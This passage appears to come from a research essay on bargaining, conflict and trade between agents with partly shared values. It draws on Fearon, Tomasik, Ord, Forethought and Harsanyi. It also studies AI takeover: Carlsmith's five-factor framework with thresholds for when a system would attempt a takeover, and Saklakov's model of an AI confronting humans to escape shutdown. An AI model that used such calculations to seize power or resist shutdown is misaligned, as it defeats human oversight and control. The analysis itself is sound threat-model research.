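So far the cost of war has been fixed, but part of it may be damage to the prize, and how much that damage matters to the agents depends on their values. In the example where war destroys 20 of 100 galaxies, each side loses the use of ten on average, so its cost is 0.1 if there is no overlap. If the overlap is 0.5, each side also regrets losing the galaxies that its opponent would have used, so its cost rises to 0.15 and the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.8.

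The opposite happens when each side finds the other's ideal future worse than an empty universe. Alexander's believer, who would see the utilitarian's universe as an abomination, might be in this position. Suppose s is −1, so each side dislikes the other's ideal as much as it likes its own. If war does no damage beyond the loss of galaxies, that loss makes no difference on balance, because each side avoids as much harm as it gives up in benefit. The range then shrinks to a single point, an equal split. If s is −2, no division satisfies both sides, though both would rather leave every galaxy empty than fight over them. Values this opposed go beyond what value fragility implies.

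Overlap can also differ between the two sides. If A gets 0.9 from B's ideal and B gets nothing from A's, A will accept any share, while B still insists on at least 40%. B could take everything without a fight. A tolerant agent therefore has a reason to seem less tolerant than it is. The model rules this out by assuming that both sides know s. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* (Bils and Spaniel, 2017) found that standard results about bargaining and war fail when states are unsure of each other's policy preferences.

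### Evidence from human conflicts

Overlap helps only if the loser gets something from what the winner does with the prize. For two egoists who each want money for themselves, s is 0 however alike they are. *Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2011) draws the same distinction for conflicts between ethnic groups. Losers don't care which other group gets a private prize, such as government jobs or oil income, but they care a good deal about who wins a public one, such as control over a country's religion or laws. For public prizes, the distance between two groups is the value one group puts on its own ideal policy minus the value it puts on the other's, which corresponds to 1 − s.

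They tested this theory on 138 countries between 1960 and 2008, using differences between languages to estimate the distance between groups. They found more conflict in countries with greater polarisation, which is highest when a few large groups are far apart. The link was also stronger where the prize seemed more public. These results support the idea that distance matters, but language is a rough guide to values. The theory also assumes some conflict and explains how intense it becomes, whereas Fearon's model is about whether it starts.

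### Carlsmith's five factors

Fearon's model has two sides who bargain. Writers on AI more often look at one side's decision, usually that of an AI system that could try to seize power. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith breaks this decision into five factors. He later illustrated them with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million:

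- *Non-takeover satisfaction* is how much the AI system likes its best option that doesn't involve seizing power. For the employee, this is keeping her job and salary.
- *Ambition* is how much it values the result of a successful takeover. The employee would have the money but would have to live abroad under a false name.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying and stealing.
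- *Success probability* is its estimate of the chance that the attempt works. The employee puts hers at about 50%.
- *Failed-takeover aversion* is how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails. The employee might go to prison.

Whether an agent wants to take over depends on which kinds of takeover are available. An agent that would like to rule a flourishing kingdom might not want to conquer it if doing so would reduce it to a nuclear wasteland. An AI system that needed allies with different values would also have to share what it gained. An agent may also care about more than one thing. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip repeatedly, but would keep them away from home for a month.

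Value fragility mainly affects the first factor. If fragility makes a human-run future nearly worthless to the system, the system has little to lose by attempting a takeover.

If the system weighs expected value, as Carlsmith roughly assumes, it attempts a takeover when

chance of success × (ambition − inhibition) + chance of failure × value of failure > satisfaction

Suppose that a system values its own ideal future at 1 and a human-run future at s. The steps needed to take over would reduce the value of success to 0.9, and failure would leave the system with s − 0.2. If s is 0, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 18%. The threshold rises to 33% when s is 0.5 and to 67% when s is 0.8. When s is 0.9, even certain success would be no better than leaving humans in charge.

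Even a small difference in values may make takeover worthwhile if it is very easy and needs no objectionable steps. Carlsmith notes that a system might then seize power even if it was 99% satisfied with a human-run world, to get the last 1%. Fragility therefore matters most when a takeover would be difficult or risky.

Carlsmith also gives reasons why a system might be content with a human-run world even if value is fragile. Humans might not optimise very hard. The system might care mostly about its current tasks, which will end long before humans reshape any galaxies. Humans might also care how things go by the system's standards, or credibly promise it a share of power.

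A promise of this kind is a bargain in Fearon's sense. If s is 0 and the chance of success is 50%, the attempt above is worth 0.35 to the system. A reliable promise of slightly more than 35% of the resources would therefore prevent a rebellion, provided the system would lose that share by rebelling. The five factors describe a decision in which the best peaceful option is already fixed, so predicting a conflict also requires explaining why the other side doesn't improve that option.

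*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) leaves out this possibility. In its model, an AI system earns one point in each period while it runs, and humans may shut it down at any time. The system can permanently remove the risk of shutdown by taking over, at a one-off cost in points. In one example, the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, and the system values each period's points at 99% of the previous period's. Staying under human control is then worth about 50 points, and taking over is worth 99 minus the cost, so the system takes over if the cost is below about 49.

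Saklakov treats alignment as all or nothing by giving an aligned system an effectively infinite cost of confrontation. The model could be extended to partly shared values by giving the system some points for each period that humans run the world after its shutdown. At half a point per period, it would confront humans only if the cost was below about 24. At 0.9 points, the threshold would be about 4.

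He concludes that no stable peace is possible if the system loses nothing by attempting a takeover, because humans would foresee the attempt and shut it down first. But in his model a takeover attempt always succeeds, and neither side can make an offer. If humans promised never to shut the system down, and it believed them, staying under their control would be worth 100 points to it, which is better than a takeover, even one that lost it nothing. So a deal exists, though humans may be unable to make the promise credible.

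### Do many competing agents soften the problem?

In the cases so far, one agent's values shape all or much of the future. Carlsmith also asks what happens if many agents share the future, each with values slightly different from yours. Many people find this less worrying than a single ruler with slightly different values, but he hasn't found a strong reason for that intuition. If the agents divide up the universe and each optimises its own part, the result might be a mixture of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which is no better for you than paperclips alone.

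The overlap model gives the same answer. If each agent's ideal future is worth 5% of yours, any division among them is also worth 5%, whether there are two agents or a million. Dividing resources among more agents does reduce risk, however. Suppose that one agent in a hundred would build something you think is excellent, and the rest would build nothing of value to you. A single ruler picked at random gives you a 1% chance of an excellent universe, while a hundred agents with equal shares give you an excellent hundredth of it for certain. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to you, the two options are equally good. If you would be nearly satisfied with a small part of the universe, equal shares are far better.

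Carlsmith considers two other reasons for hope. Competition might stop each agent from getting the last few per cent of what it wants, which may be where the extreme optimisation happens, but he struggles to find a convincing example. Agents that have to live side by side might also influence one another in healthy ways, though it isn't clear why someone whose values none of them holds would find the result better.

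One reply to Carlsmith is that a completely selfish person has very different values from the rest of humanity, which is billions of times more powerful, yet laws and moral norms usually leave that person some money and freedom. This is a good argument that a weak agent can do tolerably well among stronger ones. But it doesn't quite answer his question, because the selfish person keeps a small share of the power, and Carlsmith asks about a future in which your values have no power.

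In a later talk, Carlsmith argues that good values may also lose out in competition with "locust-like" ones, which favour growth and power for their own sake. An agent that spends some of its resources on beauty or on preventing suffering has less left for expansion. One commenter on the talk thought defence would probably be easier than attack in space, and guessed that locust-like agents would reduce the future's value by about 20%.

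Adding agents can also remove the bargaining range. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) studies three states that must agree on a single policy. Suppose policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, and three equally strong states want 0, 0.5 and 1. The winner of a war sets the policy, and fighting is as bad for each participant as moving the policy 0.1 further from its ideal. If the first state fights the middle one, the policy ends up 0.25 from the first state's ideal on average. Fighting adds a loss of 0.1, so the first state will accept no policy above 0.35. By the same reasoning, the third state will accept nothing below 0.65. Any two of these states could reach a deal on their own, but no policy satisfies all three.

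This simple version ignores the possibility that the remaining state joins the war, which can deter an attack. Gallop includes this possibility in his model and still finds wars that no offer can prevent, even though every state is fully informed and keeps its promises. He also reports that about 15% of military disputes among more than two states became wars, compared with 2% of disputes between two. Some of that gap may exist because serious disputes draw in more states.

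The difficulty goes away if the three states are dividing something like land or money and each cares only about its own share. Gallop shows that there is then always a deal they all prefer to war. For powerful agents, the risk of war therefore depends a lot on whether their values allow separate territories. Three agents that each want galaxies for their own projects can divide them up, but if they disagree about whether suffering should exist anywhere in the universe, they have to settle on one policy for all of it.

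## How much can agents with similar values gain by trading?

In Fearon's example, a deal saves only the cost of fighting, because every dollar one person gives up goes to the other. Many deals gain more. If the two sides care about different parts of the prize, each can give up what matters least to it and keep what matters most.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to build an AI system that could impose their values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the animal suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side is equally likely to win and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each on average.

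The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They would keep some members of every species and add robot animals or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as winning. Both sides would get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. Fighting uses up no resources in this example, so the whole gain comes from the terms of the deal.

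On a graph with one side's score on each axis, the gambles form a straight line between total victory for one side and total victory for the other. The Pareto frontier bows outward beyond that line. Tomasik illustrates it with a made-up curve:

ecologists' score = 100 − (welfarists' score)² / 100

Giving the welfarists their first 10 points lowers the ecologists' score by only 1 point, while giving them their last 10 lowers it by 19. Both sides therefore do better with a suitable compromise than with a gamble in which the winner takes everything. Power still affects how much each side gets. If the ecologists would win the race four times out of five, racing gives them an expected 80 points and the welfarists 20, while a deal on the curve could give the ecologists 88 and the welfarists 34.

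### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord (2015) calls this kind of bargain "moral trade" in his paper *Moral Trade*. It is trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat. They agree that he will give up meat if she donates 1% of her income to the poor. Neither would have made the sacrifice alone, and each thinks the deal makes the world better.

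People with opposite views on an issue can still trade if they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then expects the two gifts together to help their own side as much as a single $500 gift would. Each still prefers the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side's campaign.

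Both deals require the two people to agree on some things and disagree on others. Paul and Victoria weigh the same two causes differently, and Rebecca and Christopher share a cause they can support instead. Two people who agreed about everything would have no moral trades to make.

Similar values also make a moral trade harder to trust. Victoria gains nothing from the agreement if Paul would have stopped eating meat without it, so she has to believe that he wouldn't have. Ord calls this counterfactual trust. A greengrocer's customer can safely assume that the vegetables wouldn't otherwise have been free. But friends often want to help each other anyway, and Ord thinks this may be one reason why trade between them is difficult to set up. Two AI systems with nearly the same goals would have this problem too, since much of what one could offer is something it might have done without a trade.

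Ord doubts that moral trade could ever bring gains on the scale of ordinary trade. He also points out that only the parties are sure to approve of the result. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might even start eating meat, hoping others will pay him to stop.

### What would advanced agents still have to trade?

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss moral trade in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They ask whether a group with unusual values, in a civilisation that spreads through space, could trade for most of what it wants without holding most of the power. They compare such a group to a multi-millionaire who longs to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but could end up with most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money.

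Some reasons for trading would fade as technology improved. Investors often trade because they expect different things to happen, and superintelligent advice might bring their expectations together. But Moorhouse and MacAskill list four differences that would remain:

- Groups may want different natural resources, such as habitable planets or especially beautiful regions of space.
- They may care where resources are. Some might prize our own solar system, while others are indifferent between it and a distant galaxy.
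- Some may want resources soon, while others are happy to wait.
- They may feel differently about risks that nobody can remove, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

A made-up example shows how much agents can gain from the first difference. Two agents have 100 stars and 100 planets to share. One needs energy, so it gets 9 points from each star and 1 from each planet. The other needs metal, so it gets 1 point from each star and 9 from each planet. If they split everything equally, each gets 500 points. If the first takes all the stars and the second takes all the planets, each gets 900. But suppose both need energy, because both want to run computers full of happy minds and disagree only about the best kind of happiness. Both then get 9 points from each star and 1 from each planet, so after an equal split, no trade can raise one agent's score above 500 without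 lowering the other's.

Similar values can leave agents with less to trade. For example, two agents who disagree only about the final use of a resource are likely to want the same resources in the same places at the same time.

### Saturating and resource-linear values

The gains from trade are largest when one side needs very little. Values are *saturating* if a modest amount of resources satisfies them almost fully. They are *resource-linear* if doubling the resources always doubles their value. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's main example, most people would be content with a utopia that resembles ordinary life at its best, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Both groups would then get nearly the best future they can imagine.

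Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Suppose the majority's value for g galaxies is g / (g + 0.01), so that one galaxy gives it 99% of the most it could get. The utilitarians value every galaxy equally. If the two groups are equally strong and fight for everything, each can expect about half of its best achievable value. If they divide the galaxies as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, the majority gets 99% of its best achievable value and the utilitarians get all but one part in 20 billion of theirs.

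The deal hardly changes if the majority is much stronger. With a 99.9% chance of winning a costless fight, the majority would hold out for about ten galaxies. The utilitarians would still get almost all of the universe, compared with the thousandth of it they could expect from fighting.

Two agents whose utility is linear in resources gain nothing from a deal beyond what they save by not fighting. Suppose one wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples, and they have 100 identical galaxies and equal chances in a fight. A split of 50 each gives each agent half of its maximum. Moving ten galaxies from one to the other raises one score by ten and lowers the other by ten, so the frontier is a straight line. Tossing a coin for all 100 galaxies also has an expected value of 50 for each agent. As Tomasik notes, agents like these are indifferent between a guaranteed share of the resources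 and the same probability of getting everything.

The gain from trading therefore depends on how fast the value of extra resources falls. Two agents can have very different ideals and still both be easy to satisfy. Tomasik gives the example of egoists who each want one immortal copy of themselves, with perhaps a few backups. If a million such egoists fought over the universe, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a copy. A bargain could give all of them one using a tiny share of the resources.

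Saturating values don't always allow such an easy deal. *No Easy Eutopia* describes some views in which the limit applies to the value of the whole universe rather than to what humanity adds to it. If the universe already contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, anything humanity does is a small addition to the total. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so someone with this view would act as if their values were resource-linear.

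Other people may need little for themselves but care a lot about what happens elsewhere. Suppose someone counts good and bad things separately and limits how much the good can count. One flourishing star system takes them halfway to that limit. If they treat bad things the same way, one terrible star system among the 10²² within reach would keep the future below half of its possible value, so they could not take the Milky Way and ignore what the other side did with the rest. In a later *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described a person who wants their own neighbourhood to go well and everywhere else to avoid what they find repugnant. He thought such a person might get both through trade, and that this kind of view was less tenable than it looks but "not totally doomed".

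How much the parties gain also depends on when they bargain. Someone might have a few wants that saturate and one that doesn't. If they bargain while they are still poor, a small share may give them most of what they want. Once they are rich, the wants that saturate are already satisfied, and only the other one remains. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly have an early bargain in mind. They explain in the notes to *Convergence and Compromise* that the parties would be trading claims to galaxies that nobody had yet reached.

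### Hybrid goods

Resource-linear agents who want the same resources can also gain by creating *hybrid goods*, which are uses of resources that score highly on both sets of values. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, one side cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, and they create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If this society is 90% as good as each side's ideal, then filling the universe with it gives each side 90% of the most it could get, compared with 50% from an equal split.

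A hybrid can help even if only one side can make it. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser, so without a hybrid they would get two-thirds and one-third of the resources. Someone designs a staple with room for paperclips inside. Suppose filling the staples takes no extra resources, and a galaxy of them holds 30% as many paperclips as a galaxy devoted to paperclips. The staple maximiser could ask for 40% of the galaxies, up from 33%, and fill its staples with paperclips. The paperclip maximiser would get the equivalent of 72% of the galaxies (60% plus 30% of 40%), up from 67%, so both would be better off.

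Whether good hybrids exist depends on how the two agents score the possible uses of a resource. The earlier example with a million options illustrates this. Suppose each option is a way of using a galaxy, both agents add up their points over all galaxies, and their scores follow bell curves. Under a plain split, each agent uses its favourite option in half the galaxies. They could instead find the option with the highest combined score and use it everywhere. The table shows what each agent gets on average, as a share of the most it could get. In this model, the value overlap equals the correlation between the two agents' scores.

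| Value overlap | Plain split | Best hybrid | Gain over the plain split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 71% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% |

Agents with closer values gain less from a hybrid only because a plain split already gives them nearly everything. Two agents with unrelated values gain the most, because among a million options, some happen to score well with both.

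The result changes if the agents' disagreements are rare and large. In the other version of the example, where A gives ten of the million options a large bonus, a plain split gives A about 13.2 points per galaxy and B about 3.2. Any option that A prefers to this split must be one of those ten, and B values the best of the ten at only about 1.5 points on average. So there is no useful hybrid, even though the agents agree on 99.999% of the options.

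Moorhouse and MacAskill expect resource-linear values to resemble this second case. If each side's best use of a galaxy is highly specific, they think neither side is likely to gain much more from a compromise than from keeping its own resources. They argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all others, much as a few cities are far larger than most. One piece of evidence is a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence because people may not judge such ratios well and the survey covers only experiences humans have already had.

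### Annie, Bob and Claudia

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a "narcissism of small differences" could make agents with similar values worse trading partners than agents with less in common. For example, Annie and Bob both care about spiritual worship but worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's values look closer to Bob's than to Claudia's, yet she probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia. Annie and Bob both think that nobody can worship two deities at once, so they can't combine their forms of worship, but Annie could worship in a forest, which would combine her values with Claudia's.

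Suppose each pair has equal strength and 100 planets to share. Annie gets one point for each planet devoted to her own deity and none for planets devoted to Bob's. Bob scores planets the same way for his deity, so the best they can do is 50 points each. Annie and Claudia could turn all 100 planets into wooded places of worship. If each of them finds such a planet 80% as good as her ideal, they get 80 points each.

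The example supports a claim about gains from trade, but small gains are not enough on their own to cause a war. Annie and Bob can still take 50 planets each and build their own temples. If a war would be worth only 40 points to each, both prefer this division, just like the two people in Fearon's example.

Smaller gains from a deal do make peace less secure. Annie and Bob would each lose 10 points if their talks broke down, while Annie and Claudia would each lose 40, so Annie and Claudia could misjudge each other's strength by more and still prefer a deal. A shortage of hybrids may therefore make conflict somewhat more likely, as it is when war would destroy little.

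Low gains from trade are a bad sign only when each side gets little from the other's share. If Annie and Bob each thought that worship of the other's deity was half as good as worship of their own, an equal division would be worth 75 points to each of them. They would still have no hybrid and nothing to gain by trading, but they would be almost as well off as Annie and Claudia. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between how much a group gains from trade and how good the world is by its standards afterwards, and they say that the second is what ultimately matters.

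### Goods that everyone values a little

Annie and Bob may share other values, and similar agents can sometimes gain a great deal from those. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is about goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, but nobody wants enough to pay for alone. In its main example, each of a million people owns a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", meaning anything they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and doesn't care about anyone else's simulations. Without an agreement, they all simulate themselves. If they all agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of consensium, which is worth a thousand times as much to them.

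Agents can gain by all investing in a value they share, even if everyone's values are resource-linear. Similarity helps because the agents need such a value. Suppose a thousand sects each use their own planet to worship their own deity. Each sect also values silent contemplation, but only a hundredth as much per planet as its own worship. If they all switched to contemplation, each would get a thousand planets of it, which it would value as much as ten planets of its own worship, compared with the one it has now.

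The gain depends on how many agents are trading. If there were only two sects, switching would give each of them two planets of contemplation in exchange for one of worship, which is worthwhile only if they value a planet of contemplation more than half as much as a planet of worship. Two resource-linear agents could at most double the value each would get from a plain split, and Forethought points out that hybrids have the same limit. A hybrid could produce a hundredfold gain only if it were nearly ideal for a hundred sets of values at once.

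People also have an incentive to free-ride on shared goods, since each would most like to keep simulating themselves while everyone else produces consensium. Forethought found no voluntary contract that reliably solves this, and tentatively prefers a government that can tax people to pay for such goods. Two powerful agents could monitor each other more easily than a million could, but they would also have far less to gain from trading.

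### Do rich agents end up with wants that never saturate?

If resource-linear values leave little to trade, it matters how common those values will be. Moorhouse and MacAskill examine an argument that great wealth makes them dominant. Most people have some wants that saturate quickly, such as food and shelter, and others that saturate slowly or not at all. A poor person spends mostly on the first kind. As people grow richer, another unit of food benefits them less, so nearly all of their extra spending goes to the wants that saturate least.

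Forethought's later essay contains a formula that shows how strong this effect can be. Leaving out a tiny term for shared goods, a person's utility is

√(dollars spent on basics) + 0.025 × (dollars spent on self-simulations)

An extra dollar of basics is worth more than an extra dollar of simulations until the person has spent $400 on basics, and less after that. Someone with $1,000 therefore spends 40% of it on basics, and someone with $1 million spends 0.04%. The two have the same values, but the richer one behaves almost exactly like an agent that only wants simulations of itself.

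People sometimes use this argument to predict that the rich will become generous, since the desire to help others saturates more slowly than the desire for personal comfort. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources would probably go to the desires that saturate least, if anyone deliberately decides how to use them, but they doubt that those desires would be altruistic. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, collect galaxies for their own sake, or build ever more shrines to themselves. Some may want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has, and if the rival wants the same, satisfying one frustrates the other.

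As evidence, *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, this would bring in $800 billion a year, of which billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6%. This comparison is rough. According to the paper's notes, billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend. The figures also describe people far poorer than someone who owns a galaxy.

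Wealth may not have this effect. Forethought notes that people today often behave as if they spent a fixed fraction of their money on each kind of good, whatever its price. An agent like that would never spend everything on a single want, however rich it became. But even if many agents still have wants that saturate, they may end up with few resources. They would swap risky claims on distant galaxies for safe ones nearby, and agents with resource-linear values would accept that trade. These resource-linear agents could then own most of the universe and have little left to trade with one another.

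*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, applies similar reasoning to AI systems. An AI system might satisfy nearly all of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant, but if even one goal can never be fully satisfied, the system will still prefer to use the rest of the universe for that goal.

This is a good reason to expect such a system to take whatever it can get without giving anything up. It doesn't show that the system would fight for the rest because, as in Carlsmith's framework, a system that is already nearly satisfied may have a lot to lose if it tries and fails.

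## Can agents merge their values into a single goal?

After two agents make a deal, each normally keeps its own goal and monitors whether the other complies. AI systems might instead be able to build one new agent that works for both of them. A *merged goal* is a single utility function, built from those of several agents, that they all agree to pursue.

### A joint successor

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a way for AI systems to merge their values in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008). Dai compared two AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but managers and staff may pursue their own interests rather than the company's. Two AI systems could avoid that problem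 too by building a third system that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and then giving it all their information and assets. Each would have to check the successor's goal only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing system is running.

Dai suggested that any society of AI systems might merge in this way until only one agent was left. Minds that couldn't merge but could rewrite themselves might adopt a common goal, with a trusted third party to check that they had done so. That process might stop at two groups, since there would be no third party left.

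*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that machines that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This weakens the economist Robin Hanson's hope that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if those same laws also protected human property.

*Values handshakes*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes Alexander's version of the proposal. One AI system wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with thumbtacks, and both know that the first would win a war 60% of the time. They replace themselves with a successor that makes a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. The successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits best, without trading. It also deals with any third party as a single agent.

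### Why a weighted sum?

The usual argument for a weighted sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain it without much mathematics in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi was asking how to judge what is good for a society, but the same reasoning applies to a successor that serves several agents.

The theorem has two premises. The first is that the agents and the successor all rank gambles by expected utility, which follows from four axioms:

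- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if gamble X is no worse than Y, and Y is no worse than Z, then X is no worse than Z.
- *Independence*: adding the same chance of a third gamble to two others doesn't change which of them is better.
- *Continuity*: if a gamble lies between a better one and a worse one, some mixtures of those two are better than it and others are worse.

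The other premise is *ex-ante Pareto*. If one gamble is at least as good as another for every agent, the successor must rank it at least as high, and strictly higher if some agent prefers it. Together the premises imply that

successor's score = A's weight × A's score + B's weight × B's score

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Consider two coin tosses:

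| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both tosses, Ann is equally likely to get an apple or a coconut, and Bob is equally likely to get a strawberry or a coconut. Neither cares which toss takes place, so the successor must score the tosses equally. If two coconuts score zero, the successor's score for "apple and strawberry" is its score for Ann's apple alone plus its score for Bob's strawberry alone. The same kind of reasoning shows that Ann's apple adds her own score for it, multiplied by a fixed weight.

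The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The successor satisfies both premises with any positive weights, even if A's weight is a thousand times B's. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* (2018) adds that the weights may not be unique unless each agent has some pair of gambles about which it alone has a preference. Two agents with identical values fail this condition, but their weights don't matter because every choice of weights produces the same ranking.

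Weights also mean nothing without a scale for each agent's scores. If A multiplies all its scores by ten, its preferences stay the same, but its weight must be divided by ten for the successor to behave as before. Two agents that want to merge therefore need a way to agree on both the scales and the weights.

### Setting the weights by bargaining

Bargaining theory offers rules for choosing a point on the Pareto frontier, and that point then determines the weights. Suppose that A's score is u, B's score is v, and the frontier is

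v = 1 − u²

This is Tomasik's curve for the welfarists and the ecologists, rescaled so that total victory is worth 1. We also assume that failing to agree would ruin both sides, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

The *Nash solution* is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is u × (1 − u²), or u − u³, which is largest when 1 − 3u² = 0. This gives A a score of 1/√3, or about 0.577, and B a score of about 0.667.

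The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any deal the other would accept. The largest possible gain here is 1 for both sides, so they get equal scores. Solving u = 1 − u² gives each about 0.618.

Both solutions are efficient, treat sides in symmetrical positions alike and don't depend on the units of the scores. Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that Nash's is the only such solution that never changes when deals it didn't choose become unavailable. Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that is "monotonic", meaning roughly that better options for one side never leave that side worse off.

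Nash's solution can fail this second test. Suppose the frontier consists of two straight lines, one from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and the other from there to (1, 0). Both solutions give each side 0.75. A new technology then moves the frontier to a single straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), so for any score A gets above zero, B can get more than before. Nash's solution now gives A the maximum of 1 and B only 0.7, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each about 0.77. Many other rules are possible, and *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a family of them with Nash's at one extreme.

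On the original curve, raising A's score by a tiny amount lowers B's by 2u times that amount. A successor that maximises a weighted sum will stop where A's weighted gain exactly matches B's weighted loss:

A's weight = B's weight × 2u

At the Nash point, 2u is about 1.155, so if the weights add up to 1, A's weight is about 0.54 and B's about 0.46. The table also includes a rule that the economist Philipp Peitler defends in *Rational Bargaining* (2023). It scales each side's scores so that the disagreement point counts as 0 and that side's best possible deal as 1, then adds them.

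| Rule | A's score | B's score | Weights for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights after scaling | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Nash | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.54 and 0.46 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

Small changes in the weights noticeably change the result. Raising A's weight from 0.50 to 0.55 increases A's score by almost a quarter. A flatter frontier makes the successor even more sensitive to its weights.

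### When a weighted sum gives everything to one side

Alexander's 60–40 mix is the most extreme case of the problem, because no choice of weights makes a successor prefer it. Suppose there are 100 identical galaxies and both original systems have resource-linear values. A successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 scores 52 points for a 60–40 mix (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40) but 60 for paperclips alone, so it will make no thumbtacks. With equal weights, every division of the galaxies scores the same.

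The bargaining solutions can find that mix. Suppose a war would reduce each side's expected share by a tenth of the prize, leaving the paperclip system with 0.5 and the thumbtack system with 0.3. Both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions then give them 0.6 and 0.4. But the frontier is a straight line, so a weighted sum can single out only its endpoints.

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed a similar problem two months after his original proposal. In his example, one AI system gets 1 point if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 point if at least 60% becomes staples. They can't both succeed, but they could both fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or by taking half the universe each. A successor that adds their scores will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the chances are as close as 51%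 and 50%. The system with the less promising goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge.

The two systems could instead toss a coin before building the successor and give it only the winner's goal. Each needs only a better chance of success than it would have without a deal, so the coin can be weighted to reflect their strength, although Dai thought each would want a chance close to 50%. In Alexander's example, a coin that picks paperclips 60% of the time gives the paperclip side an expected 60 galaxies and the other side 40.

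The coin toss has to come first because a successor that maximises expected utility would have no reason to toss a coin. Peitler makes this argument about an arbitrator who has to give an indivisible object to one of two people. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both recommend a coin toss. But the expected utility of a toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, so it can't be higher than both. An arbitrator who strictly prefers the toss to both outcomes therefore breaks the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem.

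Peitler concludes that the arbitrator should keep the axioms and give up the two bargaining solutions. He thinks the coin appeals to us for other reasons, such as guarding against a biased arbitrator or settling a tie. He also quotes the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5% of cases. This is reasonable for an arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides, but two agents who are free to refuse a merger will each compare it with what they could get on their own.

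A fixed division avoids the need for a coin toss. The original systems can instruct the successor to make paperclips in 60 named galaxies and thumbtacks in the other 40. This division works well if the galaxies are identical. If some later turn out to be better for thumbtacks, the successor will need permission to swap them, and the merged goal starts to look like an ordinary treaty administered by one system.

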